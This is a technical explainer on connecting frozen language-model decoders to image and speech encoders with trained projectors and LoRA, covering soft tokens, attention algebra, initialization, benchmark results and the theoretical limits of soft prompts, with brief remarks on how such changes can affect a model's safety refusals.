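# Teaching Frozen Language Models to Read New Kinds of Input with LoRA: Methods, Costs and Effects on Safety

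## What is a frozen decoder, and what does LoRA add to it?

The large language models behind today's chatbots are *decoders*, which means they produce text one token at a time and predict each token from everything before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A lookup table turns each token into a word vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and every later step is arithmetic on those vectors. If a second network can turn a photograph, a recording or a long document into vectors of the same length, the decoder can take those vectors as input in place of word vectors. Researchers call them *soft tokens*. Each takes up one place in the sequence, as an ordinary token does, but matches no word in the vocabulary.

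A decoder trained only on text has no built-in way to use such vectors, so some part of the system must be trained to handle them. Retraining the whole model takes a lot of compute and may make it worse at what it already does well. The alternative is to keep the decoder *frozen*, which means leaving its original weights (the numbers it learned from text) unchanged, and to train small added parts instead. One part sits in front of the decoder and produces the soft tokens. Another, which is optional, sits inside the decoder and adjusts how it processes them. This inside part is usually low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

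### From pixels and sound to soft tokens

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical way to feed images to a decoder. The software resizes the picture so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, then cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An *encoder*, here a vision network from Qwen2.5-VL, turns each patch into a vector. A *projector*, here a two-layer network, pools each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one and maps the result to the width of the decoder's word vectors. Each soft token therefore covers 28 × 28 pixels, and a picture of 448 × 448 pixels becomes 256 soft tokens.

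Sound is handled in the same way, except that the vectors represent stretches of time instead of regions of space. IBM's speech-reading models, described in *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), start from 80 numbers for every 10 milliseconds of audio, each recording the energy in a different frequency band. They stack neighbouring sets of numbers in pairs, so the encoder receives 50 vectors a second. The projector then takes the encoder's output in windows of 15 vectors and reduces each window to 3, so the decoder receives 10 soft tokens for each second of speech. The written prompt contains a special audio marker, which the software replaces with the soft tokens.

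At least for speech, the projector does not seem to turn its input into something close to words. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer projectors between frozen speech encoders and frozen decoders, then measured the cosine similarity between the soft tokens and the word vectors in the decoder's vocabulary. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An ordinary word vector typically has a neighbour in the vocabulary at 0.55 to 0.63, but the nearest word vector to a soft token was typically at only 0.11 to 0.14. The decoders still transcribed speech from these soft tokens.

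### Inside the decoder

Soft tokens and word vectors now form one sequence, with one vector per position, and the decoder treats all positions alike. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula for attention that decoders still use. Stack the position vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. Three weight matrices turn each row into a query, a key and a value:

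$$Q = XW_Q, \quad K = XW_K, \quad V = XW_V$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ holds one score for each pair of positions, which is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with that number. The softmax turns each row of scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, and the output for a position is the weighted average of all the values. In a decoder, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight is zero and a prediction can depend only on what came earlier. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, combines their results.

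These four matrices are the *attention projections*. Queries and keys determine which positions a given position draws on, values determine what information those positions pass on, and the output projection determines how that information enters the receiving position's vector. Changing $W_Q$ can therefore redirect attention towards an image without altering the information the image contributes, while changing $W_V$ alters that information without redirecting attention.

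The MLP widens each position's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and narrows it again. The layer adds the output of each part to that part's input, so information accumulates from layer to layer. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The decoder outputs a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

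Some designs treat soft tokens a little differently. Shapourian and colleagues remove the causal mask between the soft tokens of an image, so that each can attend to all the others, because patches have no natural left-to-right order. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the vectors in the decoder's first three layers.

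### Training through weights that do not move

A training example consists of an input such as an image, a question about it and the correct answer. Call the soft tokens $Z$, the question $q$ and the answer tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The loss is the usual one for language models, restricted to the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid Z, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

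Here $\theta$ stands for the trainable parameters only. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective with $\theta$ limited to the projector's parameters. The soft tokens add nothing to the loss because no word is the right prediction at those positions.

Every training step still requires a forward and a backward pass through the full frozen decoder, however small the part being trained. Improving the projector requires calculating how a small change in each soft token would change the probability of the right answer, and that depends on every layer between the soft tokens and the answer. Backpropagation calculates this with the chain rule, working back from the answer through the attention and MLP layers to the soft tokens and then into the projector. The optimiser then updates only the projector.

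The loss also explains the odd geometry of soft tokens. It falls when a vector makes the frozen decoder more likely to produce the right answer, whether or not that vector resembles a word vector.

### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed their method as a cheap way to adapt large models to new text tasks. Take a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices:

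$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r}$$

For an input column vector $x$, the layer computes $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. The original term $Wx$ is unchanged. In the added term, $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them to the full output width. The *rank* $r$ therefore limits the update to responding to at most $r$ directions in the input and changing the output along at most $r$ directions. For a square matrix $W$ 4,096 wide and a rank of 64, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 3% as many numbers as $W$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes.

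Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. The product $BA$ is then zero, and at the first step the adapted model computes exactly what the original did. Setting both matrices to zero would also achieve this, but training would never begin. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradients of the two matrices are

$$\nabla_B \mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A \mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top g\, x^\top$$

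The gradient for each LoRA matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both matrices are zero, both gradients are zero too. If $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, $B$ changes at the first step, and $A$ can change once $B$ is no longer zero.

One could also start $A$ at zero and $B$ at random. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, compared the two options and found that starting $B$ at zero gives better results on average. Their analysis suggests that this is because it allows larger learning rates before the model's outputs become unstable. A later theoretical paper, *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025), likewise concludes that with the commonly used Adam optimiser, learning is both stable and efficient when $B$ starts at zero but not when $A$ does.

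There is less agreement on which matrices to update. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention projections and froze the MLPs for simplicity and parameter efficiency, leaving experiments on the MLPs to later work. The Granite-speech models apply LoRA only to the query and value projections. *AuRA* (2026) applies it to all four attention projections and the MLPs, but only in the early layers. The system discards its speech encoder after training, so those layers must take over converting raw audio into a form that the deeper, unmodified layers can use.

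### How much of the decoder to change

Using a frozen language model to read new kinds of input and LoRA both date from June 2021, but were largely unrelated at first. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) trained an image encoder from scratch by passing gradients through a frozen decoder of 7 billion parameters, which received two soft tokens per image. Hu and colleagues developed LoRA while looking for an affordable way to customise GPT-3. In January 2023, *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) froze the image encoder too, and trained only a connecting network, the Q-Former. Its 32 learned query vectors gather information from the image by attention and become 32 soft tokens. In April, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which replaced this connector with a single matrix and then unfroze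 the decoder. The same year, *On Decoder-Only Architecture for Speech-to-Text and Large Language Model Integration* (Wu, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) added LoRA to a decoder that reads speech.

Between them these systems cover the three choices open to a developer.

**Training only the projector** is the BLIP-2 approach, which the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as a template for joining frozen models through a small trained bridge. Because nothing in the decoder changes, it behaves exactly as before when given plain text. Lee and colleagues have since used the approach on GLM-5.2, a decoder with 743 billion parameters.

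**Another option is to add LoRA to the decoder.** Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) compare this fairly cleanly with the first option in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. They trained a projector between a speech encoder and the decoder Qwen2.5-7B, once with the decoder untouched and once with rank-64 LoRA on all four attention projections, and kept the other settings the same. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, LoRA lowered the share of words wrong from 2.01% to 1.70% on the easier test set and from 4.77% to 3.56% on the harder one. On more varied speech from outside the training data, the share fell from 12.21% to 10.99%. LoRA therefore improved a system that already worked, though the results come from a single decoder.

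Wu and colleagues first trained the audio front end alone, then trained it together with rank-2 LoRA. Translation into English from 13 languages improved by about 1.5 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. Part of that gain may come from the front end's additional 100,000 training steps in the second stage.

**Some methods retrain the whole decoder.** LLaVA first trains only the projector, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, then trains the projector and the whole decoder together. Qwen3-VL follows the same order with far more data. It trains the projector on 67 billion tokens, then all its weights on about a trillion tokens in the next stage alone. The Qwen Team mixes in text-only data to protect the model's language ability, and reports that the largest Qwen3-VL model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks.

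Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had found the opposite in 2021. Fine-tuning the decoder instead of freezing it lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 24.0% on questions about images, a task the system had not trained on. They attributed the drop to the small amount of captioned data relative to the text the decoder had learned from. The two results are compatible if narrow data causes the damage, but the systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this.

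Developers can also combine these options. Shapourian and colleagues, for example, retrain the decoder's shared weights and add LoRA that acts only on image tokens. Some developers instead include images early in the decoder's original training, which takes much more paired data.

### Separate and merged adapters

After training, a LoRA update can be kept separate or merged into the model's weights. Merging means computing $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and storing the result in place of $W$. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, which Hu and colleagues list as one of the method's main advantages. Anyone who still has $A$ and $B$ can undo the merge by subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. People who receive only the merged weights can't turn the update off this way, so it affects every input they give the model, including plain text.

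A separate adapter requires a little extra computation and can be turned off. Applying it selectively is known as *gating*. The Granite-speech models enable theirs only when a prompt contains audio, and use it to transcribe or translate. The same decoder can then answer from the resulting text with the adapter off. Saon and colleagues argue that this design preserves the text model's abilities and safety by construction. This is true of the text-only pass, which runs the original computation, but the guarantee does not cover the pass that reads the audio.

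Safety training is further training that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals depend on the same weights that LoRA or full retraining modifies. A loss computed only on captions or transcripts doesn't measure whether the model still refuses such requests, so a changed decoder might lose some of its refusals.

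## What can a decoder read with no change to its weights?

Adding LoRA to a decoder makes sense only if training a projector alone isn't enough. Early results suggested that it isn't. BLIP-2, which trained only its connecting network, scored 34.0% on MMMU, a test of university-level exam questions with images, and Lee and colleagues note that researchers blamed the limited capacity of such connectors. When Lee and colleagues tried the approach on a much larger decoder, GLM-5.2, it scored 71.4%, but it scores 63.6% on the same questions without the images, so the images added only 7.8 points.

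A *blind control* is a test that removes the new input and keeps everything else the same. Large decoders can answer many "visual" questions from general knowledge or the wording of the options, so the useful number is the difference between the scores with and without the new input.

### Fitting a projector to GLM-5.2

The system's encoder has about 400 million parameters and comes from Kimi K2.6, a vision-language model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The projector has about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% as many as GLM-5.2.

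Kimi already has a projector, trained for its own decoder, and Lee and colleagues converted it instead of starting from random weights. The old and new decoders share 95,369 vocabulary tokens, and each has its own word vector for every one of them. Least squares finds the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that best turn one set of vectors into the other:

$$\min_{W,c}\ \sum_{t} \left\lVert W e_t^{\text{old}} + c - e_t^{\text{new}} \right\rVert^2$$

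The projector's last layer is linear, so this map folds into it and adds no parameters. Fitting the map takes minutes on one GPU, but the result isn't very accurate. For the Qwen3 decoders in the same study, the squared error on held-out tokens was 77–89% of the squared length of the target vectors. The map therefore gives only a rough starting point for training the projector.

Training has two stages, both of which update only the projector. The supervised stage uses 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources, with text written by a newer Kimi model. The reinforcement learning stage uses 16,384 competition mathematics problems turned into pictures. The text prompt only tells the model to solve the problem in the image, so the decoder has to read the picture to answer correctly. The decoder writes several answers to each problem, and training adjusts the projector to make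 the higher-scoring answers more likely.

### How much the images add

Lee and colleagues also fitted a projector to Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter decoder from Nvidia. They tested it on MMMU, the harder MMMU-Pro, and BLINK, a set of 14 perception tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
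|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The gain of 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro is solid evidence that GLM-5.2 uses the images, but their effect varies by task. Images raised accuracy by 24.4 points on questions about spatial relations and by 4.1 points on locating objects. They lowered it by 14.1 points when the task was to judge which of two surfaces is darker, because reasoning about the picture led GLM-5.2 away from a better guess.

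With the same encoder, data and training settings, larger Qwen3 decoders scored higher on MMMU-Pro, but only up to 14 billion parameters. The models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 31.9%, 41.3%, 45.3% and 43.4%. Their blind scores stayed flat, so the rise up to 14 billion reflects better use of the images. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored about 12 points higher than the 14-billion model, but their training settings differed, so size may not explain the whole gap.

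Lee and colleagues conclude that the task, not the decoder, now limits performance, because the two largest decoders finished within 0.1 points of each other. That seems premature, since GLM-5.3 reached 62.9% with the same encoder and recipe, against a blind score of 41.9%, although the generation and scoring settings differed slightly. Very heavy image noise lowered GLM-5.3's score to 41.3%, about its blind level, while moderate noise made no clear difference.

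The clearest failure is on questions with several images, where GLM-5.2 gained only 1.8 points. The scoring software could find no answer in 44.5% of its responses, compared with 1.7% when the same questions came without images. When the software finds no answer, it picks an option at random. If those picks are right at the average chance rate of 37%, the answers it could read were right about 42% of the time, so unreadable output is only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues blame the training data, which never included two images in one example, and conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge from single-image training at any size. Nemotron gained 8.8 points, which fits this conclusion less well.

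A further experiment supports the idea that data is the main problem. Lee and colleagues trained the GLM-5.2 projector on 1,000 examples of one skill at a time and tested it with all of a question's images combined into one picture. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two photographs, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at judging visual similarity. The pooled score on the other 13 BLINK tasks rose by a few points in nearly every case. However, training on functional correspondence (matching parts that serve the same purpose in different objects) slightly lowered accuracy on held-out examples from the source of the training data, though it helped on BLINK.

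Apart from its general knowledge, the decoder probably contributes little to basic visual perception. A linear classifier applied to GLM-5.2's soft tokens separated objects from background with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the decoder's 78 layers raised this by at most 0.03. The information in the soft tokens does not take the form of words. On average, an image soft token had a cosine similarity of 0.059 with its nearest word vector, against 0.057 for random vectors. The average image vector and the average text vector start almost at right angles and reach a cosine similarity of 0.91 by the last layer.

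Lee and colleagues also changed GLM-5.2's internal vectors at the image positions. On pictures of dogs, adding a direction calculated for "cat" raised the score of "cat" above that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, while control directions changed at most one answer. The same method almost never worked on the smaller Qwen3 decoders, even though they answered the unedited questions correctly, so this account of how GLM-5.2 handles images may not apply to other models.

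### How the projector suppressed reasoning

Qwen3 and GLM-5.2 can write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer. In the supervised stage, every training answer had this block empty, so that the projector learned from immediate answers. As a result, the Qwen3 models often skipped the reasoning when later given an image with reasoning mode on, which Lee and colleagues had not expected.

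| Qwen3 size | Responses with reasoning after supervised stage | MMMU-Pro after supervised stage | MMMU-Pro after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 19% | 26.5% | 31.9% |
| 8B | 26% | 35.6% | 41.3% |
| 14B | 81% | 44.5% | 45.3% |
| 32B | 62% | 44.4% | 43.4% |

No decoder weight had changed, so the effect must have come through the soft tokens. Training makes the target text more likely, and that text includes the empty block. The loss therefore falls both when the soft tokens describe the image well and when they push the decoder to answer immediately, with no term to distinguish the two.

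Reinforcement learning restored reasoning at every model size, again by changing only the projector. The reward helps explain this, because in the Qwen3 runs a response with an empty reasoning block received no reward. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose by more than 5 points in the two smaller models and hardly changed in the larger ones, which had mostly kept reasoning without it.

Lee and colleagues argue more generally that behaviour taught through a projector works like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger prompt can override it, and any guarantee about behaviour that rests on the projector is weak. They base this mainly on how the system is built, but their results offer some support: the reasoning switch in the prompt often overcame the projector's influence in the 14B and 32B models. The side effect occurs only when the prompt contains an image.

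### When one linear map is enough

To find out how simple the connection can be, Kielian and colleagues built a speech projector with one weight matrix and a normalisation step on each side. In their best pair of models, it has about 2 million parameters and joins the encoder of Whisper-Small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, to Google's Gemma-3-4B. This pair got 2.98% of words wrong on the easier LibriSpeech test set and 7.31% on the harder one. Whisper-Small's own decoder got 4.05% and 8.36% wrong, but it had not trained on LibriSpeech, so the comparison shows that a linear connection is good enough, but not that it makes a better recogniser.

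Gemma-2-2B, which was trained only on text, did almost as well as Gemma-3-4B, which may have had an advantage because its original training included images. Gemma-2-2B got 3.24% of words wrong on the easier set and 8.02% on the harder one. A weaker pairing, the small speech encoder Moonshine with Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 7.14% wrong on the easier set. The length of the soft-token vectors also matters. Forcing every vector to length one raised Gemma-2-2B's error rate on the easier set to 7.30%, and learning a common length during training brought it back to 3.27%.

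If a single matrix can join an encoder to a decoder, one might also let a trained projector work with a different decoder without further training. A similar method works for ordinary words. Kielian and colleagues took the words that Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B have in common and replaced Gemma's vectors for them with Qwen's, converted with a least-squares map and rescaled. Gemma then scored 77.5% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 78.7% before the change. With random maps, it scored at chance.

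In one study, a speech projector trained for Gemma-2-2B could be reused with another decoder only after more training on speech. The study added a linear map, called a bridge, to convert the projector's soft tokens for Gemma-3-4B and other decoders. With the bridge fitted to word vectors or text, none of 628,167 transcripts across 113 configurations had an error rate below 50%. With the bridge fitted to the projector's own soft tokens, the error rate in Gemma-3-4B was 3.22%, as good as in the original decoder. But fitting that bridge requires transcribed recordings and backward passes through the new decoder, as does training a new projector.

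A bridge fitted to one encoder also tends to fail on another. Its output was useless in 14 of 16 tests on another encoder's soft tokens and partly readable in the other two. A single linear bridge fitted to both encoders' soft tokens handled both, with error rates of 3.09% and 4.27%, so the failures don't happen because a linear map is too simple.

The likely reason is that words and speech occupy different parts of the decoder's input space. Only 2 of 12,000 speech soft tokens had any word vector among their ten nearest neighbours. Word vectors have about 28% of their squared length along their 64 main directions, while soft tokens have only 5–7% along those same directions. A map fitted to words therefore learns mostly about directions that speech hardly uses. Moving soft tokens closer to words does not help. One kind of bridge put them about as close to word vectors as word vectors are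 to each other, but the transcripts were still unusable.

These results all come from tests on English read aloud, with decoders of up to 4 billion parameters. However, they are consistent with the GLM-5.2 result, where a map between word vectors was a useful starting point but the projector still needed training through the new decoder.

### What soft tokens can and can't do to attention

Work on *soft prompts* also gives a theoretical reason to expect limits. Soft prompts are soft tokens that are trained for one task and stay the same for every input. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) found that they work about as well as retraining the whole model once the model has billions of parameters. But *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) examined what such prompts do inside a frozen model and found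 that they are strictly less powerful than retraining.

Take one attention head, and let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that text position $i$ gives to text position $j$ when there is no soft prompt. Call the head's output at that position $t_i$. Now put soft tokens in front of the text. Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to soft token $k$, let $\alpha_i$ be the sum of these weights, and let $u_k$ be the value vector of soft token $k$. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all of them. Soft tokens add terms to that sum but leave the scores between text tokens alone, so

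$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,u_k$$

Suppose a word gives attention weights of 0.6 and 0.3 to two other words. If the soft tokens take half of its attention, those weights become 0.3 and 0.15. The ratio is still two to one, and no soft prompt can change it. In that layer, the prompt can only shrink the original output and add a mixture of its own value vectors. LoRA on the query or key projection changes the attention scores, so it can change the ratio.

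Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full retraining reached 85% accuracy. A *prefix*, which is a stronger kind of soft prompt with separate trained vectors at every layer, got 0%. Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. A model trained on a random mix of four tasks, without being told which one to do, reached at least 90% on each of them with the right prefix. A deeper model learned to sort and then add one, a new combination of old skills, with 93% accuracy. It got 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which none of its training tasks had required.

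In a four-layer model, rank-1 LoRA learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters got 0%. The LoRA was applied to the MLPs, so the experiment shows the advantage of changing weights in general but did not test changes to the attention projections. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* by treating the trained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. A prompt gives the predictor evidence about which task it faces, but some tasks require changing the weights.

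The equations assume that the text vectors entering the layer are the same with and without the soft tokens, which is true only in the first layer. After that, the shift $\sum_k \alpha_{ik} u_k$ has altered the text vectors, so their queries and keys differ and the attention among them can change. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the effect on the next layer is narrower than what retraining can do. Their derivation leaves out the MLPs, and they say their results may not extend to large models.

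Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that extension. They found that prefixes in large language models perform worse than LoRA, even though they change attention patterns considerably. They attribute this to a trade-off that follows from the same equation. A long prefix makes $\alpha_i$ large and leaves the input with little influence, while a short one has little effect when the input is long.

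Even with this limit, a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights approximate any function from a broad class of continuous ones, as Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. Each soft token holds one example input and its output. The layer compares the actual input with these examples and averages the outputs of the closest ones. This doesn't contradict the limit, because their input is a single token, so there is no attention among text tokens to rearrange. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a related proof for whole sequences, which requires a suitable frozen model, and points out that such proofs don't show that training would find the right vectors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a fixed prompt can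 add only a limited amount of new information, however long the prompt is.

### From fixed prompts to images and sound

The equations also apply to soft tokens that come from an image, since they hold for any soft tokens in front of the text, whether or not they are the same for every input. For a given image, the ratios of attention among the words of the question stay fixed in the first layer. But the value vectors $u_k$ now depend on the image, so they add a different shift for a picture of a dog than for a picture of a bus. This lets a projector supply new information about each input, while a fixed soft prompt is mostly limited to selecting a task.

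The limit also doesn't apply to attention from the question to the image, which reading an image mainly depends on. Training the projector changes the soft tokens' keys, so it can make particular words attend to a patch. The words' queries in the first layer don't change, so the soft token must produce a key that matches them. The same vector must also produce a useful value through $W_V$, and useful keys and values in every later layer. Petrov and colleagues suspect that a conflict of this sort keeps fixed prefixes from using all the directions available to them. LoRA can ease this conflict by changing the projections.

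Comparisons between patches are a harder case because the GLM-5.2 projector maps each patch separately, so the frozen decoder has to make any comparison with operations it already has. It evidently had the operations it needed to match points between photographs, since the targeted training more than doubled accuracy on that task without changing a decoder weight. A lack of suitable operations therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure on several images.

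The position of the soft tokens is a smaller complication. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that soft tokens at the input are equivalent to a fixed prefix at every layer if they come first and the decoder is causal. Images usually come in the middle of a conversation, so in deeper layers their vectors also depend on the text before them. This may matter little in practice. Lee and colleagues tried both placements on the 14B Qwen3 decoder, each with and without bidirectional attention among the image tokens. After the supervised stage, all four versions scored between 32.5% and 33.6% on MMMU-Pro with reasoning off.

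Theory therefore doesn't rule out reading images or speech with a frozen decoder, and the experiments show that it works for many tasks. But adapting the decoder sometimes helps a lot. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) fine-tuned different parts of a vision-language model on simple perception problems and found that most of the improvement came from training the language model, while also training the projector brought no benefit. *UIPress* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compresses a screenshot from about 6,700 soft tokens to 256 and reports that LoRA on the decoder contributes more to performance than any other component.

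## How do low-rank changes to attention help a decoder read compressed tokens?

UIPress applies LoRA to the decoder's query and value projections, so it can change both which tokens the decoder attends to and what information it takes from them. A few lines of algebra show how this works and why the same updates also affect how the decoder processes ordinary text.

### Changing where attention goes

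Take one attention head, and let $x_i$ be the vector entering the layer at position $i$, written as a column. It may belong to a word or to a soft token. The frozen matrices give position $i$ the query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and position $j$ the key $k_j = W_K x_j$, and the score between them is $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. LoRA adds $\frac{\alpha}{r} B_Q A_Q x_i$ to the query, so the score becomes

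$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{\alpha}{r\sqrt{d_k}}\,(A_Q x_i)^\top (B_Q^\top k_j)$$

The added term is a dot product of two lists of $r$ numbers, one from the attending position and the other from the key of the position it might attend to. With rank 1, each list is a single number, so attention from a word to a soft token rises when the word's vector points along one trained direction and the soft token's key points along another. With rank 16, the update can add up 16 such pairings. All heads in a layer share $A_Q$, but each has its own rows of $B_Q$, so the same feature of a word can redirect attention differently in different heads.

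If $\delta_{ij}$ is the added term, then after the softmax the ratio between the weights on positions $j$ and $m$ is multiplied by $e^{\delta_{ij}-\delta_{im}}$. LoRA can therefore reverse a preference between two soft tokens. It can also change the ratio between two words, which soft tokens alone can't do in the first layer. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the same for every position $j$, it cancels out and the weights stay the same. Many decoders also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which complicates the formula, but the same reasoning applies.

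Compression creates a particular need for such an update because it can reduce the share of attention an image gets. If all scores were equal and a position could attend to 2,000 text tokens, an image of 6,517 soft tokens would get 77% of the attention, but the same image compressed to 256 soft tokens would get only 11%. Adding $\ln(6517/256) \approx 3.2$ to the score of every soft token would restore the original share. Real scores are far from equal, but a trained decoder has presumably learned some balance between image and text, which compression disrupts. A query update can correct this if the soft tokens' keys share a component. A compressor trained at the same time can also correct it by producing vectors with different keys.

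### Changing what attention brings back

Let $w'_{ij}$ be the new attention weights and $v_j = W_V x_j$ the original values. LoRA on the value projection adds $\frac{\alpha}{r} B_V A_V x_j$ to each value, and the output of the head becomes

$$o'_i = \sum_j w'_{ij} v_j + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_V A_V \sum_j w'_{ij} x_j$$

The first sum contains the same information as before, mixed in different proportions. The second term computes $r$ numbers from the attention-weighted average of the input vectors and uses them to add a vector along at most $r$ directions. This can bring in information that the frozen $W_V$ discards. A compressed token that averages 25 patches may well carry useful information in directions that single patches never used, and the frozen projection was not trained on those directions.

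The query and value updates also act at different positions. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, point out that, within one layer, changing an image token's query does not affect the output at any text token. That output depends only on the text token's own query and on the keys and values of the tokens it attends to. So when a decoder writes text about an image, the query update acts directly through the text positions, and the value update acts mainly through the image positions.

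### A rank-one example

In a simplified example, suppose every vector has two entries, the three frozen projections leave vectors unchanged, the LoRA scale is 1, and we ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A word with vector $(1, 0)$ attends only to two soft tokens, $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 2)$. Its scores for them are 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

For the query update, take

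$$A_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $A_Q$ extracts 1 from the word, and $B_Q$ adds that 1 to the second entry of the query, which becomes $(1, 1)$. This adds $1 \times 0 = 0$ to the score for $z_1$ and $1 \times 2 = 2$ to the score for $z_2$, so the scores become 1 and 2 and the weights swap.

For the value update, take

$$A_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

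This adds the second entry of each input vector to the first entry of its value. The value of $z_1$ stays at $(1, 0)$, while the value of $z_2$ changes from $(0, 2)$ to $(2, 2)$.

| Update | Weight on $z_1$ | Weight on $z_2$ | Output at the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | (0.73, 0.54) |
| Query only | 0.27 | 0.73 | (0.27, 1.46) |
| Value only | 0.73 | 0.27 | (1.27, 0.54) |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.73 | (1.73, 1.46) |

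The value update adds 0.54 to the first entry with the original attention weights and 1.46 after the query update moves attention to $z_2$. Each update makes the other more effective in this case, which is one reason to train them together.

### The same update acts on ordinary text

The updates can also change how the decoder processes a prompt without an image, because the formulas are the same for word vectors and image vectors. Suppose the soft tokens in the example are replaced with two words whose vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Before the updates, the first word again gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is $(0.73, 0.27)$. With both updates, the scores are equal, so the weights are 0.5 each, and the output is $(1.00, 0.50)$.

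The query update leaves attention over plain text unchanged only if its added term is the same for every word a position can attend to. The value update has no effect on plain text only if $A_V$ maps those words' vectors to zero. Training could find such matrices, since soft tokens and word vectors start out in quite different directions. But the loss covers only answers about images, so it doesn't penalize changes to how the model processes plain text. The query update also has to respond to text vectors to redirect attention from words to the image. And in GLM-5.2, at least, the average image and text vectors grow much more alike in the deeper layers, so an adapter has less to distinguish them by.

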